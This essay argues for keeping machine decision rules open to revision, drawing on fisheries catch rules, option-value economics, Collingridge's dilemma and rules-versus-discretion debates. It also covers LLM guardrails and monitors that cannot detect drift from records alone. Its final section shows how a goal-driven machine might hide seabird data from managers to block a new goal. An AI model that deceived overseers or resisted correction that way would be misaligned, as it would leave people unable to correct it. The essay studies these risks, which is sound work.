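# Keeping machine decision rules open to revision in environmental and safety decisions

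## What a machine decision rule is and why it may need changing

A machine decision rule is a computed procedure that turns measured inputs into an action or a recommendation that people normally follow. Fisheries agencies use such rules to set catch limits, and dam operators use them to time water releases. Collision warnings in cars rely on them, and some governments use them to determine who is eligible for care. A rule may be one line of arithmetic or a large trained model. Either way, people choose the rule in advance, and the computation then applies it to each case.

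Deciding beforehand makes answers consistent and quick, and it gives interested parties less room to argue over each result. But what people decided can turn out to be wrong or go out of date. Since at least 1960, writers on automation have argued that people should rely on such rules only if they keep the ability to change them. A rule's parts can fail separately and need different remedies, so knowing what those parts are helps in judging that argument.

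### The parts of a rule

Fisheries are a good place to look, since agencies publish their rules and keep records of the changes. The California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Harvest Control Rules* describes the most common kind as a link between the estimated state of a fish stock and the catch, or amount of fishing, that managers want. A toy version looks like this:

- If the estimated stock is 400 tonnes or more, the catch limit is 10% of the estimate.
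- If the estimated stock is below 400 tonnes, the catch limit is zero.

So a survey estimate of 1,000 tonnes gives a limit of 100 tonnes. The numbers are invented, but real rules have floors too. SPRFMO's *Annex 12*, a proposed rule for jack mackerel in the South Pacific, sets the limit to zero when the stock's biomass (the total weight of the fish) drops below a fixed level.

Even the toy rule has five parts. Its input is the stock estimate. Its model of the world, meaning its assumptions about how things work, is implicit in the 10% figure, which makes sense only if the stock can replace about a tenth of its weight each year. The objective function, which scores outcomes as better or worse, is also implicit. Here it is the largest catch that the stock can sustain, and the designers used it to pick the 10%. The floor is a threshold. The permitted actions are the outputs the rule can produce,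 in this case a single number once a year, so the rule cannot close one bay for a month or order a second survey.

The United States manages Pacific sardine with a more developed version of this rule. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Review of Management Provisions for Pacific Sardine* (2026) gives the catch target as (biomass − cutoff) × fraction × share of the stock in US waters. With a biomass of 400,000 tonnes and a fraction of 15%, the target is (400,000 − 150,000) × 0.15 × 0.87, or 32,625 tonnes.

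| Part | Toy rule | Pacific sardine rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Estimated stock | Estimated biomass of fish aged one year or more; three-year average sea temperature |
| Model of the world | The stock replaces 10% of itself a year | Sea temperature predicts how many young fish join the stock; 87% of the stock is in US waters |
| Objective | Largest lasting catch | Several goals, including stable catches, no overfishing and enough food for predators |
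| Thresholds | Floor of 400 tonnes | Cutoff of 150,000 tonnes; fraction between 5% and 20%; catch never above 200,000 tonnes |
| Permitted actions | Set one annual limit | Set a seasonal target, or close the main fishery and allow only small-scale fishing |

The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Pacific Sardine Specifications and Management Measures for 2026–27* (2026) put the biomass at 30,158 tonnes, about a fifth of the cutoff, so the formula gives a catch of zero for the main fishery. The biomass figure came from the previous year's assessment because nobody had produced a new one.

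### How a rule goes wrong

Suppose the water around the toy fishery warms and the fish grow more slowly, so the stock adds 6% a year instead of 10%. The survey and the arithmetic are still right, but the model is now wrong. The boats take 10% from a stock that replaces only 6%, so it shrinks by 4% a year. The limit falls from 100 tonnes to 96, then to 92. No single year's decline looks alarming, but after 23 years the stock is below the floor. This growing gap between the conditions a rule was built for and those in which it runs is called drift.

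Something like this is probably happening to real stocks, though unevenly. Ma, Huse and colleagues (2026), in *Global Marine Fishery Stock Productivity Under Climate Change*, related the productivity of 710 stocks to physical and biological conditions and found large differences between stocks and regions. They think climate change may call for substantial adjustments to catch rules. *Bottom Temperature Effect on Growth of Multiple Demersal Fish Species* linked temperature to fish growth on the Flemish Cap, a fishing ground in the Northwest Atlantic, and recommended including temperature in stock assessments. *Over a century of global decline in the growth performance* cites models in which maximum body sizes shrink by 14–24% over 30 years under high emissions, but it also cites observations of average sizes both falling and rising in warmer water, so a single fixed safety margin would be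 too large for some species and too small for others.

One response is to put temperature into the rule, as the sardine managers did. This replaces one assumption with another, that temperature drives the supply of young fish. *Evaluating robustness of harvest control rules to climate-driven variability* (Wildermuth, Tommasi and colleagues, 2024) compared the sardine rule with alternatives in simulations and found that it may bring more variable catches and more closures, especially if that assumption is wrong. Government scientists rechecked the link in 2025 and still found it statistically significant. The rule also makes a more basic assumption, that West Coast sardine form two subpopulations, and it manages the northern one. Recent genetic work points instead to a single population from the Gulf of California to Canada, so the council has reopened the whole rule.

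Suppose instead that the water stays cool and the sensors work, but the public comes to value the seabirds that eat the fish. Nothing in the rule is false, and it still delivers the largest lasting catch, but its objective has failed because people no longer want only that. They might prefer to take 6% of the stock and raise the floor to 600 tonnes, which would cut the limit on a 1,000-tonne stock from 100 tonnes to 60.

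The dispute over Atlantic menhaden, a small oily fish that ospreys and striped bass eat, comes close to this. Managers have assessed the stock as not overfished. But they also use a stricter fishing target that leaves food for predators, as Shore Daily News' *ASMFC approves phased cuts to menhaden catch limits* explains. In November 2026, after receiving more than 48,000 written comments, the managing board cut the coastwide catch limit by about 17% over two years. It also tied the Chesapeake Bay's share to that limit, which reportedly lowers the bay's cap from 51,000 tonnes to 33,847 by 2028.

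<!-- Correction: the marker label "WVTF_PLACEHOLDER" in the paragraph above should read "S1". -->

The two sides disagree about facts as well as values. In WVTF's *Atlantic menhaden board takes steps to limit controversial harvest* (2026), the fishing companies argue that no scientific evidence warrants a cut, while environmental groups reply that coastwide figures could hide a local decline in the bay. Both accounts imply that the board changed its goals, but the environmental groups' account implies that it also fixed a gap in the data.

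Finally, suppose a faulty sensor reads 2,000 tonnes when the true stock is 1,000. The limit doubles from 100 tonnes to 200. If natural growth adds 10% a year and the fault persists, the stock shrinks by a tenth each year and falls below the 400-tonne floor after nine years. The fishery stays open because the rule compares the floor with the doubled reading. It closes only after sixteen years, when fewer than 200 tonnes are left. A cap on the catch would limit the damage before anyone found the fault, and the council caps the sardine catch partly to guard against errors in the biomass estimate.

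Input errors can also make limits too strict. After stock assessments in 2023 suggested low numbers, US managers cut the 2025 catch limits for three West Coast groundfish species by 28% to 60%. Newer science then showed more fish than the assessments had suggested. According to The Log's *Emergency Groundfish Rule Brings Welcome Relief to West Coast Fleet*, many boats had meanwhile stayed in port because even a small accidental catch of these species could end a trip.

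### Who may change what

A revision is a lasting change to the rule itself. In an override, a person sets aside the rule's output in one case but leaves the rule unchanged. If the manager of the toy fishery distrusts the reading of 2,000 tonnes and announces a limit of 100, that is an override. It protects the fish this year, but the same sensor will produce the same error next year. Whoever runs the operation day to day normally has the power to override.

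A correction is a revision made because the rule failed to meet its intended standards. Examples include recalibrating the sensor and lowering the 10% to 6% once the fish grow more slowly. Scientists or technical staff usually find the fault and propose the repair, and the responsible agency adopts it. Making a correction quickly can require special powers. US fisheries law, for example, lets the federal agency issue emergency rules without the usual lengthy procedure, which allowed the groundfish limits to rise by roughly 10% in early 2026.

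A goal change is a revision people make because they now want something different from the rule. Scientists can estimate how many fish the birds need, but they can't determine by measurement how much catch to give up for them. That choice normally falls to a legislature or a board with a public mandate, such as the one that voted 11–7 on menhaden.

A single number can combine a scientific estimate with a policy choice. The safety buffer in the sardine rules is one example. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Action in Development* describes how scientific advisers evaluate the uncertainty in the estimate, while the council chooses how much risk of overfishing to accept. In 2014 the council moved the sardine rule to a better-supported temperature index, which looks like a correction. It also raised the upper bound on the harvest fraction from 15% to 20%, and its review treats the choice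 of bounds as policy.

Switching off a rule stops it from operating altogether. An operator can often do this in an emergency, but permanent withdrawal is usually up to the agency that adopted the rule. Somebody also has to decide what applies once the rule is off. Without the toy rule, the catch limit could be zero, or there could be no limit. South Africa faced a similar choice in 2026, after a virus killed large numbers of sardines. Mail & Guardian's *Sardine fishing in South Africa on hold after mass mortality* (2026) reported that when temporary measures expired on 31 October, the government allowed no sardine fishing until it had approved new ones. A dam has no equivalent to halting fishing, because keeping the gates shut is also a decision about the water.

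The South African case also shows that override and revision can happen separately. Officials had set the annual quota of 51,800 tonnes from a survey made before the outbreak. According to four environmental organisations, later recommendations left that quota unchanged and restricted how much of the remainder each rights holder could catch, first to 25% and then to 33%. The organisations also complained that the group making the recommendations was only advisory, and that officials had to weigh the evidence themselves.

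### The argument for keeping rules changeable

The case for openness to revision fits into three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every rule rests on assumptions, about the world and about what people want, that may be false or become false.
2. A machine applies those assumptions at scale until someone changes the rule.
3. Some of the resulting harm cannot be undone.
4. So a rule should run only where someone has the information, authority and means to change it in time.

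All three premises are at least partly empirical. Assumptions can obviously be false, but it takes evidence to know how often and how quickly they fail. The claim about scale depends on the setting. People have more chances to object to an error in a catch limit that a council debates every year than to the same error in software running in a million cars.

Irreversibility is the hardest to establish. The Log's *Sardine Populations and Fisheries Harvest Control Rules May Need to Respond* notes that most West Coast sardine fisheries have been closed since 2015. The closures don't prove that fishing did lasting damage, because sediment records show nine major sardine recoveries and declines over 1,700 years, and such cycles occur even without commercial fishing. Caution can also do permanent harm, such as when a small operator goes out of business during a closure that turns out to be unnecessary.

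The conclusion also depends on the value judgement that avoiding permanent harm is worth the drawbacks of keeping a rule changeable. Someone could accept all three premises and still prefer more extensive testing beforehand, or wider safety margins. Economists' work on the value of waiting and David Collingridge's work on why technologies become hard to control are relevant to that choice.

A revision comes "in time" only if people notice the fault, agree on a change and put it into effect before the harm becomes permanent. For slow drift in the toy fishery, a review every few years would probably be enough. A collision warning leaves only seconds to act, so people have to make any revision to its rule between accidents.

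The mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early version of this point in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960). He observed that machines may act so fast that human criticism arrives long after it is relevant. The power to stop a machine is not enough, he argued, if people lack the information to know when to use it. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He wrote that if people cannot interfere effectively once a machine has started, they had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". On the argument above, people can rarely be that sure, so they should keep the ability to interfere.

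Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist, disagreed with Wiener in the same journal that September. He insisted that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Samuel's point is fair against claims that machines have wills of their own, but it does little to weaken the case for revision, because the toy rule has no will and still depletes the stock by following its instructions. A further problem is whether a more capable, goal-directed machine would accept correction, a property called corrigibility.

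*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) examines guardrails, the filters that block forbidden outputs from language models. It proves that, if a model can produce any finite string of text, a perfect filter exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. An algorithm can decide this for a list of banned phrases, but not for a policy that forbids every program that would perform a harmful action.

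Their passage on humility and revisability does not depend on that proof. They argue that even when a rule is perfectly enforced, someone remains responsible for choosing it, judging whether it is adequate and revising it as circumstances change. They also worry that a restriction may suppress the warning that would expose its defect, and this concern applies well beyond language models. A fishery that stays closed, for example, produces no catch records that might show the floor was too high. Overseers therefore need information, time and authority, which a human approval step alone does not supply.

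Amer and colleagues ask that no policy be exempt from reconsideration merely because it is precisely stated or successfully enforced. They do not treat every objection as sound or every change as an improvement. Their demand is modest and leaves open how easy revision should be.

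## Theory: what openness to revision is worth and what it costs

Keeping a rule open to revision has benefits and drawbacks that must be weighed against each other. In the 1970s, economists studying land use found a way to quantify both.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a tract of wild land that someone could develop now or later. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how much people will come to value the land in its natural state. An owner who waits can still build if the wild land turns out to be worth little. Being able to decide later therefore adds some value to preservation, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, studied the same kind of problem.

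Economists call this credit "option value", or "quasi-option value" when they want to distinguish it from an older idea based on risk aversion. The OECD describes it as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency has to run a rule for two periods. Rule A earns 100 per period under normal conditions and 20 under changed ones. Rule B is more cautious and earns 70 in either case. There is a 30% chance that conditions have already changed, and the agency will learn at the end of period one whether they have.

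Rule A earns 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 per period on average, or 152 in total, while rule B earns 140. An agency that must choose one rule and keep it should therefore choose A. An agency that can revise its rule should start with A and switch to B only if conditions turn out to have changed. If switching has a cost c, the agency earns 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (70 − c) on average in period two.

| Strategy | Period one | Period two | Total |
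| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep A | 76 | 76 | 152 |
| Keep B | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Start with A, switch to B if conditions have changed | 76 | 91 − 0.3c | 167 − 0.3c |
| Start with B, switch to A if conditions are normal | 70 | 91 − 0.7c | 161 − 0.7c |

With c at 10, the open version of A earns 164, which is 12 more than keeping A. The gain falls to zero when c reaches 50, because switching then costs as much as it saves.

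The last strategy matters if A does permanent damage, because an agency that starts with A cannot then leave it. A is still the better of the two fixed rules. But with c at 10, starting with B and moving to A earns 154, slightly more than the 152 from A. This is a simple example of Arrow and Fisher's result, since the cautious start with B gives up 6 in period one and more than recovers it later.

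The example so far assumes that the agency learns the truth for certain. In practice, it may start with A but sometimes get a false alarm and switch to B under normal conditions. Each needless switch loses 40, made up of 30 in earnings and 10 in switching costs. If this happens in a share f of normal cases, the average loss is 0.7 × 40 × f, or 28f. That cancels the gain of 12 when f is about 43%, at which point half of all alarms are false. Because a needless switch loses the same 40 that a justified one gains, the agency comes out ahead as long as more than half of its alarms are real. If it also misses half of the real changes, it breaks even when f is only about 21%.

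The example also assumes that the agency learns the truth whichever rule it runs. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning and note that Arrow and Fisher assumed it too. This assumption can easily fail for machine decision rules. If only rule A produces the data that would reveal a change, as when a closed fishery yields no catch records, then the agency learns nothing by starting with B. It therefore never has grounds to move to A, and its expected total drops to 140.

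Caution can also do permanent harm. A strict catch limit that leads owners to scrap their boats may be as hard to undo as a lax one that depletes the stock. Option value is a reason to prefer whichever choice is easier to reverse, which isn't always the one that looks safer for the environment.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* later concluded that irreversibility affects investment decisions in this way more widely than economists had recognised. But the effect fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) extends the idea to uncertainty about future preferences, which it finds can also be a powerful motive for conservation. Openness to revision can therefore be valuable even when an agency has all its facts right, because people's preferences may change.

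### Collingridge's dilemma

The agency in the example knows the odds, the payoffs and the cost of switching. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought that people dealing with a new technology rarely know any of these. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he described a "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's life people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, change has become slow and expensive.

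*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed the car's design and use, but nobody could foresee the problems with air pollution and leaded petrol. Now everyone can see the problems, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them as well. Collingridge called this entrenchment. A fishery's catch rule can become entrenched in the same way if owners buy boats to suit its limits and processors build plants to handle the expected catch.

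Collingridge thought attempts at better prediction were doomed, so he advised people to make decisions that they could easily correct. He called such decisions corrigible, using the word more broadly than people do when they apply it to machines that accept correction. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, review his wider work. Together with Croy's account, it suggests several questions to ask about a rule before adopting it:

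- How quickly and cheaply would anyone discover a mistake?
- How much worse is the outcome while the mistake lasts?
- How much does the remedy cost, and how long does it take to work?
- If nobody knows the cost of a remedy, does the option at least have low fixed costs, so that abandoning it wastes little?
- Do other options remain available?
- Does the system have long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs or specialised infrastructure? Collingridge took these as signs that correction would be slow and expensive.

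An error in the toy fishery's rule is easy to remedy, since a vote is enough to change 10% to 6%, but it is hard to discover, because a decline of 4% a year is difficult to distinguish from ordinary variation. A rule for a large dam has the further problem that the dam is expensive to replace if the rule assumed the wrong river flows.

Some mistakes are also hard to detect because they produce evidence that seems to support them. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners expand supply in case future demand is high. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply by using more energy, and the forecast appears to have been right. Monitoring would not reveal the error, because the expansion itself caused demand to grow.

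Croy's main objection is that correctability costs money, and that Collingridge's own scepticism about prediction leaves no way to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Mistakes may also be rare or trivial, and an urgent problem may justify a less flexible approach.

In the worked example with c at 10, openness gains 40 whenever conditions have changed, so its average value is 40 times the chance of a change. If monitoring costs 5, it is worthwhile only when that chance is above 12.5%. Someone who doesn't know whether the chance is 1% or 30% therefore can't tell whether monitoring is worthwhile.

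This is a good argument against making every technology as correctable as possible, and Croy concludes only that some of the options under development should be correctable. The argument is weaker against the rules considered here. Fisheries agencies have long records of how stocks behave. They can't predict the next change exactly, but they can often tell which side of a threshold like 12.5% they are on.

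### The case for keeping rules fixed

People, unlike fish and rivers, adjust their behaviour to what they expect an agency to do next year, and the best-known argument for binding rules is based on this. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a well-informed government that always does what is best in the current situation can produce worse results than one that commits to a rule in advance.

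One of their examples is a flood plain where, from society's point of view, nobody should build. Suppose, using invented numbers, that living there is worth 10 to the residents, that an unprotected town would lose 30 to floods, and that a levee costs taxpayers 20. Once the houses exist, it makes sense to spend 20 on the levee to avoid losing 30. People can foresee this, so they build the houses. Society gains 10 and pays 20, for a net loss of 10. If the government could bind itself never to build the levee, nobody would move in and the loss would be zero.

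Patents have the same structure. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expect that policy have less reason to invent.

A policymaker who chooses a later policy takes people's earlier actions as given, even though those actions depended partly on what people expected the policy to be. Choosing the best policy at each moment therefore ignores the policy's effect on earlier behaviour. Kydland and Prescott showed that this omission is harmless only when the later policy has no influence on that behaviour or when the behaviour makes no difference to the outcome.

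A catch rule can fall into this trap. If boat owners expect managers to raise the limit once enough crews depend on it, they have a reason to buy more boats, and raising the limit may then really be the kindest choice available. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) argues that firms are especially sensitive to risk because they can't recover most investments but can usually postpone them, so a government that wants them to invest needs stable and credible policy. An agency that keeps its own options open may therefore lead firms to put off investing.

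Revision can also cause instability. When a policy changes, people change their behaviour, so the model behind the policy needs new estimates, which lead to another change in policy. Kydland and Prescott found that in most of their examples this process settled on a policy, though not the best one available. In some plausible cases it never settled, and attempts to stabilise the economy made it less stable.

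The commitment argument applies to some machine decision rules more than others. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, identifies two conditions for the commitment problem. People's present choices must depend on what they expect the government to do, and those choices must affect others. Catch limits can meet both conditions. The threshold of a collision warning hardly meets the first, since few drivers would drive differently today in expectation of a software update next year. The commitment argument therefore gives little reason not to correct that kind of rule.

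Stokey also thinks many of the biggest policy blunders come from incompetence or special-interest pressure, and that hard-to-change rules may protect against both. In her model, far-sighted and short-sighted governments alternate at random. If short-sighted ones are likely enough, a simple fixed rule can be better than discretion, because it restrains them a lot and makes policy only slightly worse under a far-sighted government.

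Legal philosophers value stability for a different reason. In *The Morality of Law*, Lon Fuller listed constancy through time among eight requirements for governing by rules. He argued that "a law that changes every day is worse than no law" (quoted in INFLIBNET's *Lon L. Fuller*). Marmor (2003), in *The Rule of Law and its Limits*, explains that many activities that law regulates take planning and preparation, so people can't follow rules that change too often. But he treats stability as a rough standard, and thinks law can also change too slowly.

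Fuller's requirements applied to general rules that people have to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) points out that he recognised other ways of governing, including "managerial direction", which may suit some administrative tasks better. Machine decision rules can be of either kind. A formula for care eligibility determines what people can count on, so frequent changes would do the damage Fuller feared. Recalibrating a sensor is closer to management, because nobody's plans depend on the old error.

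An open rule also invites lobbying. Fleet owners who want a higher limit can pay for favourable studies and try again at every review. They can also game the rule. For example, if falling catch rates lead to a cut, they have a reason to report steady ones. In the worked example, such pressure would add false alarms. If it caused a needless switch in half of normal cases, the open rule would earn 150, 2 less than keeping A.

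Making rules hard to change doesn't get rid of this pressure, because interested parties can focus on influencing their adoption instead. Collingridge worried about fields in which a few experts dominate. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Once such an error is in a rule, barriers to revision make it harder to correct.

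### Fixing the procedure and leaving the rule open

A natural reply is to fix the procedure for revision in advance and leave the rule itself open. An agency would commit to review dates, to the evidence that counts, and to a notice period before any change. Some fisheries already do this with metarules, which set out beforehand when managers may depart from a catch rule. Kydland and Prescott argued against discretion but left similar room for revision. They wanted simple rules, so that everyone could see when a policymaker deviated, and they wanted changes to be slow and difficult except in emergencies. They mentioned that Congress could legislate economic policy rules that would take effect only after two years.

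The reply works well against the complaint about planning, because a boat owner who knows that the limit can change only every third year, with a year's notice, can plan almost as well as under a permanent limit.

Fixing the revision procedure does less for the commitment problem. Suppose the government reviews its flood policy every five years and builds levees wherever they are worth more than they cost. This procedure is fixed, but people will still build on the flood plain because they can predict that the government will then build levees to protect them. To prevent this, the procedure would have to exclude some reasons for revision. A procedure for setting catch limits, for example, might allow a higher limit when surveys find more fish, but not when owners have bought more boats. Such an exclusion will be hard to maintain when fishing crews are out of work, and it may sometimes be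 cruel.

A fixed procedure gives companies less to lobby over. They can still dispute the survey, but only with evidence that the procedure recognises. It also helps if outsiders can see when officials break the procedure. Stokey describes a similar trade-off for central banks. A bank may do better to fix its exchange rate, which the public can observe, than to control the money supply, even if the exchange rate gives it somewhat less control over inflation. An agency might likewise prefer a simple trigger that everyone can check to a more accurate one that only its own modellers understand.

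The procedure for revising a rule can be wrong too. Its trigger may track the wrong variable, or its list of acceptable evidence may leave out something nobody had thought of. If nobody can change the procedure, it is just a larger fixed rule, but if people can change it, the objections to revising the rule also apply to revising the procedure. Probably nothing solves this completely, but making the procedure harder to change than the rule limits the problem. People would rarely need to change it, and an attempt to do so would attract attention.

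Delays in revising a rule reduce the benefit of keeping it open to revision. In the worked example, if a notice period delays the switch until halfway through period two, the gain from openness falls from 12 to 4.5, and it disappears if the delay lasts 80% of the period. An emergency exception recovers some of the lost gain, as it did for West Coast groundfish in 2026, but it also gives people who want a change a reason to call their situation an emergency. The exception is easiest to defend for clear errors such as a broken sensor, where a correction takes nothing from anyone who relied on the rule in good faith. Even then, acting fast is risky because a quick software fix may get less testing than a slow one.

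### How often to review

A procedure also has to specify how often reviews happen. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models how errors build up between checkpoints. The model is meant for AI agents that carry out long chains of tasks, but the arithmetic applies more generally.

The analysis divides the work into units, such as one cycle in which a coding agent edits a program, tests it and tries again. Each stretch between checkpoints starts in a correct state. If all the earlier units in the stretch were correct, the next one is correct with probability at least p. A stretch of L units is therefore free of errors with probability at least p^L. The units don't have to be independent, because p is already conditional on the earlier units being correct.

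The designer next chooses a target τ, the lowest acceptable guarantee that a stretch is free of errors before anyone checks it. The longest stretch that meets the target is

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p at 0.95 and τ at 0.5, L* is 13, since 0.95 to the 13th power is about 51% and to the 14th about 49%. Raising p to 0.99 extends the stretch to 68 units. Keeping p at 0.95 but demanding a guarantee of 90% cuts it to 2. The interval therefore depends heavily on τ, which is a choice about how much risk to accept.

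The model applies to a catch rule if each year counts as one unit. If the rule's assumptions have at least a 95% chance of surviving each year, given that they have survived so far, managers who accept a 50% guarantee that the assumptions still hold could review the rule every 13 years, while those who want 90% would need to review it every two years. In the worked example, the chance that conditions are normal is only 70%, so no interval meets a 90% target. The agency would then need a lower target, shorter units, or a rule that does tolerably well when its assumptions fail, such as rule B.

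Li and colleagues also put limits on the risk that errors survive the checks. They assume that a checkpoint leaves correct work alone and repairs incorrect work with probability at least q. For k checkpoints, the probability that at least one of them leaves an error in place is at most

1 − [p^L + (1 − p^L)q]^k.

A task of 100 units with a checkpoint every 13 units has eight checkpoints, including one at the end. With p at 0.95 and q at 0.99, the bound is 3.83%, compared with 0.99% for a single check at the end.

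These figures don't show that one final check is safer. The first covers a failure at any of the eight checkpoints, including failures that a later checkpoint repairs, while the second covers only errors that remain at the end. Both are also upper limits, so the true risks could be in the opposite order, and Li and colleagues say that the bounds can't rank the two schedules. The comparison also uses the same q for both, although a reviewer may well find it harder to untangle 100 units of work than 13. Finally, a single check at the end comes too late for harm that can't be undone, so Li and colleagues want checks before serious irreversible actions as well as at regular intervals.

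The assumption that checkpoints never spoil correct work is strong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people checking AI output sometimes turn right answers into wrong ones, and say designers must measure how well a check works in its actual setting. If each of eight reviews had an independent 5% chance of damaging a sound rule, the chance of damaging it at least once would be about 34%. More frequent review catches drift sooner but gives people more chances to make needless changes.

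More frequent reviews also don't help if the reviewers look only at the system's own records. Li and colleagues prove that if two situations leave identical records but the system has drifted from its goal in only one, no monitor that reads only those records can judge both correctly. Adding more monitors of the same kind doesn't change this. The toy fishery's faulty sensor is an example, because a reading of 2,000 tonnes looks the same whether the stock is 2,000 tonnes or 1,000. Reviewers would need an independent survey to tell the difference.

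Surveys and reviews cost money, and Li and colleagues leave open whether intermediate checks are worth what they cost. In the worked example, a review that is always right is worth 12. One that raises a false alarm in a fifth of normal cases is worth about 6, so an agency that pays 10 for it would do better to keep rule A without the review.

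## Theory: changing the goals of a system already in use

The agency in the worked example had the same goal in both periods, and only the conditions could change. But people can also stop wanting the results a rule was designed to produce, even while it still produces them. The menhaden dispute was partly a case of this, and so was the decision to rewrite the goals of a harvest model for Delaware Bay on the US East Coast. Designers can make goals easier or harder to change. If the system plans ahead, they also have to consider whether it would accept a new goal.

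### How values change

Engineers who design for values such as safety or privacy tend to settle on the relevant values once, early on. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2018), in *Design for value change*, noted that researchers had paid little attention to values that change while a technology is in use, and proposed a taxonomy of such changes. Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, a commentary that van de Poel co-wrote, describe five types:

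- A new value emerges, as sustainability did for energy technology.
- An old value becomes relevant to a technology. Health became relevant to wind turbines after studies found that their noise could cause problems for people living nearby.
- Priorities shift. Car designers first concentrated on protecting the people inside, and later gave more weight to pedestrians and cyclists.
- A value takes on a new meaning. People used to think of privacy mainly in terms of space, such as a room of one's own, and now think of it mainly in terms of data.
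- The value stays the same but its practical requirements change. When the European Union outlawed battery cages, farmers had to house hens differently in the name of animal welfare.

Only some of these are strictly goal changes. Nobody wanted turbines to make the neighbours ill, so a new noise limit is largely a correction based on better evidence. The shift in car design is closer to a pure goal change, because no measurement can settle how much a pedestrian's safety should count against a driver's.

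New values are still emerging in the energy sector. *Value Change in Energy Systems* (van de Poel and Taebi, 2022) gives energy justice and energy democracy as examples. Ignoring such changes can be expensive. TU Delft's *Value change in the energy transition* cites Germany's nuclear plants, which closed early after safety came to matter more.

### Designing for values that may change

Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend three design features. One is adaptability, which means that people can change the system itself. For example, if a dam's water-release program stores the weights it gives to electricity, irrigation and fish as settings, the operator can give fish more weight without commissioning a new program.

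Flexibility in use means that people can use a system in different ways without changing it. For example, a household that has come to care more about saving energy can use a thermostat's manual control to turn down the heating.

A system is robust if it keeps working acceptably without anyone changing it. A building may be technically robust if its energy performance stays steady as the climate changes. A design has value robustness if it remains good enough when people rank or interpret their values differently.

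In the terms used for catch rules, adaptability makes revision easier. Flexibility is closer to override, because each household decides for itself and the default stays the same. Robustness reduces the need for both revision and override.

To find a value-robust design, Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest listing several sets of values and choosing the option that scores best on average across them. Here is how that might look for the toy fishery, with invented scores:

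| Share of stock caught | Score if people value only the catch | Score if people value only seabirds | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| 8% | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| 6% | 60 | 85 | 72.5 |

The 8% rule has the best average, although it is not the best rule under either set of values. An adaptable rule might do better. If managers start at 10%, and there is an even chance that they will have to switch to 6% at a cost of c, they can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (85 − c), or 92.5 − 0.5c. That beats the robust 8% rule if c is less than 35.

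Robustness is therefore most attractive where change is expensive, as with buildings and dams. But it can make change harder, because designers may give up adaptability and flexibility to make a system robust. The average covers only the values that somebody thought to list. If nobody had thought of seabirds, the calculation would have favoured 10%.

*Introduction to Topical Collection* (Alleblas, Melnyk and van de Poel, 2024) lists adaptiveness, flexibility and modularity among the emerging requirements for energy systems, and says that all of them need further scrutiny.

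### Trying out a goal before adopting it

People often don't know whether they want a new goal until they see what it would lead to. But letting them experiment on a live system is risky, because a passing preference could change what the system does. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, propose a design pattern called "branch and compare goals" for this problem.

The system starts from its current authorised goal and creates separate branches, each with a different goal or set of priorities. People use simulations or prototypes to compare the likely consequences, and record their reasons if they want a change. Whoever has the authority then decides. The live system keeps its old goal until engineers have checked the chosen one against any constraints. In one example, a community compares an investment plan that favours energy output with one that favours preserving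 land. A participant can't change the project just by mentioning a new preference to the system.

The pattern takes time, and Zhu and colleagues think immediate adjustment may be better for small, reversible choices. They also worry about framing, since whoever picks the branches can steer the outcome, so they want participants to see contrasting framings and to be free to reject every option.

They have evaluated the pattern only through their own analysis of hypothetical cases, and haven't tested whether it helps people choose better. Parts of it do exist in working software. Google's What-If Tool lets users change how heavily false positives count relative to false negatives and compare the resulting thresholds. The designer of a collision warning has to make the same trade-off between needless alarms and missed crashes. But the tool's documentation doesn't set out a full process for recording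 reasons and authorising a change, which is the part of the pattern that protects the live system.

### Why a machine might resist a new goal

Unlike a catch formula, a machine that chooses its actions by predicting their consequences might be able to prevent its own replacement. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains why such a machine could have a reason to try.

Suppose such a machine runs the toy fishery and scores outcomes only by the tonnes landed. It predicts that managers who see the latest seabird figures will give it a new goal, and that landings will then fall from 100 tonnes a year to 60. Keeping the figures from the managers therefore scores 40 tonnes a year higher under its present objective. This remains true even if the machine learns that its designers always meant it to protect seabirds, because it evaluates the new goal by its present objective.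 The argument requires only a fixed objective and enough ability to plan, not a survival instinct.

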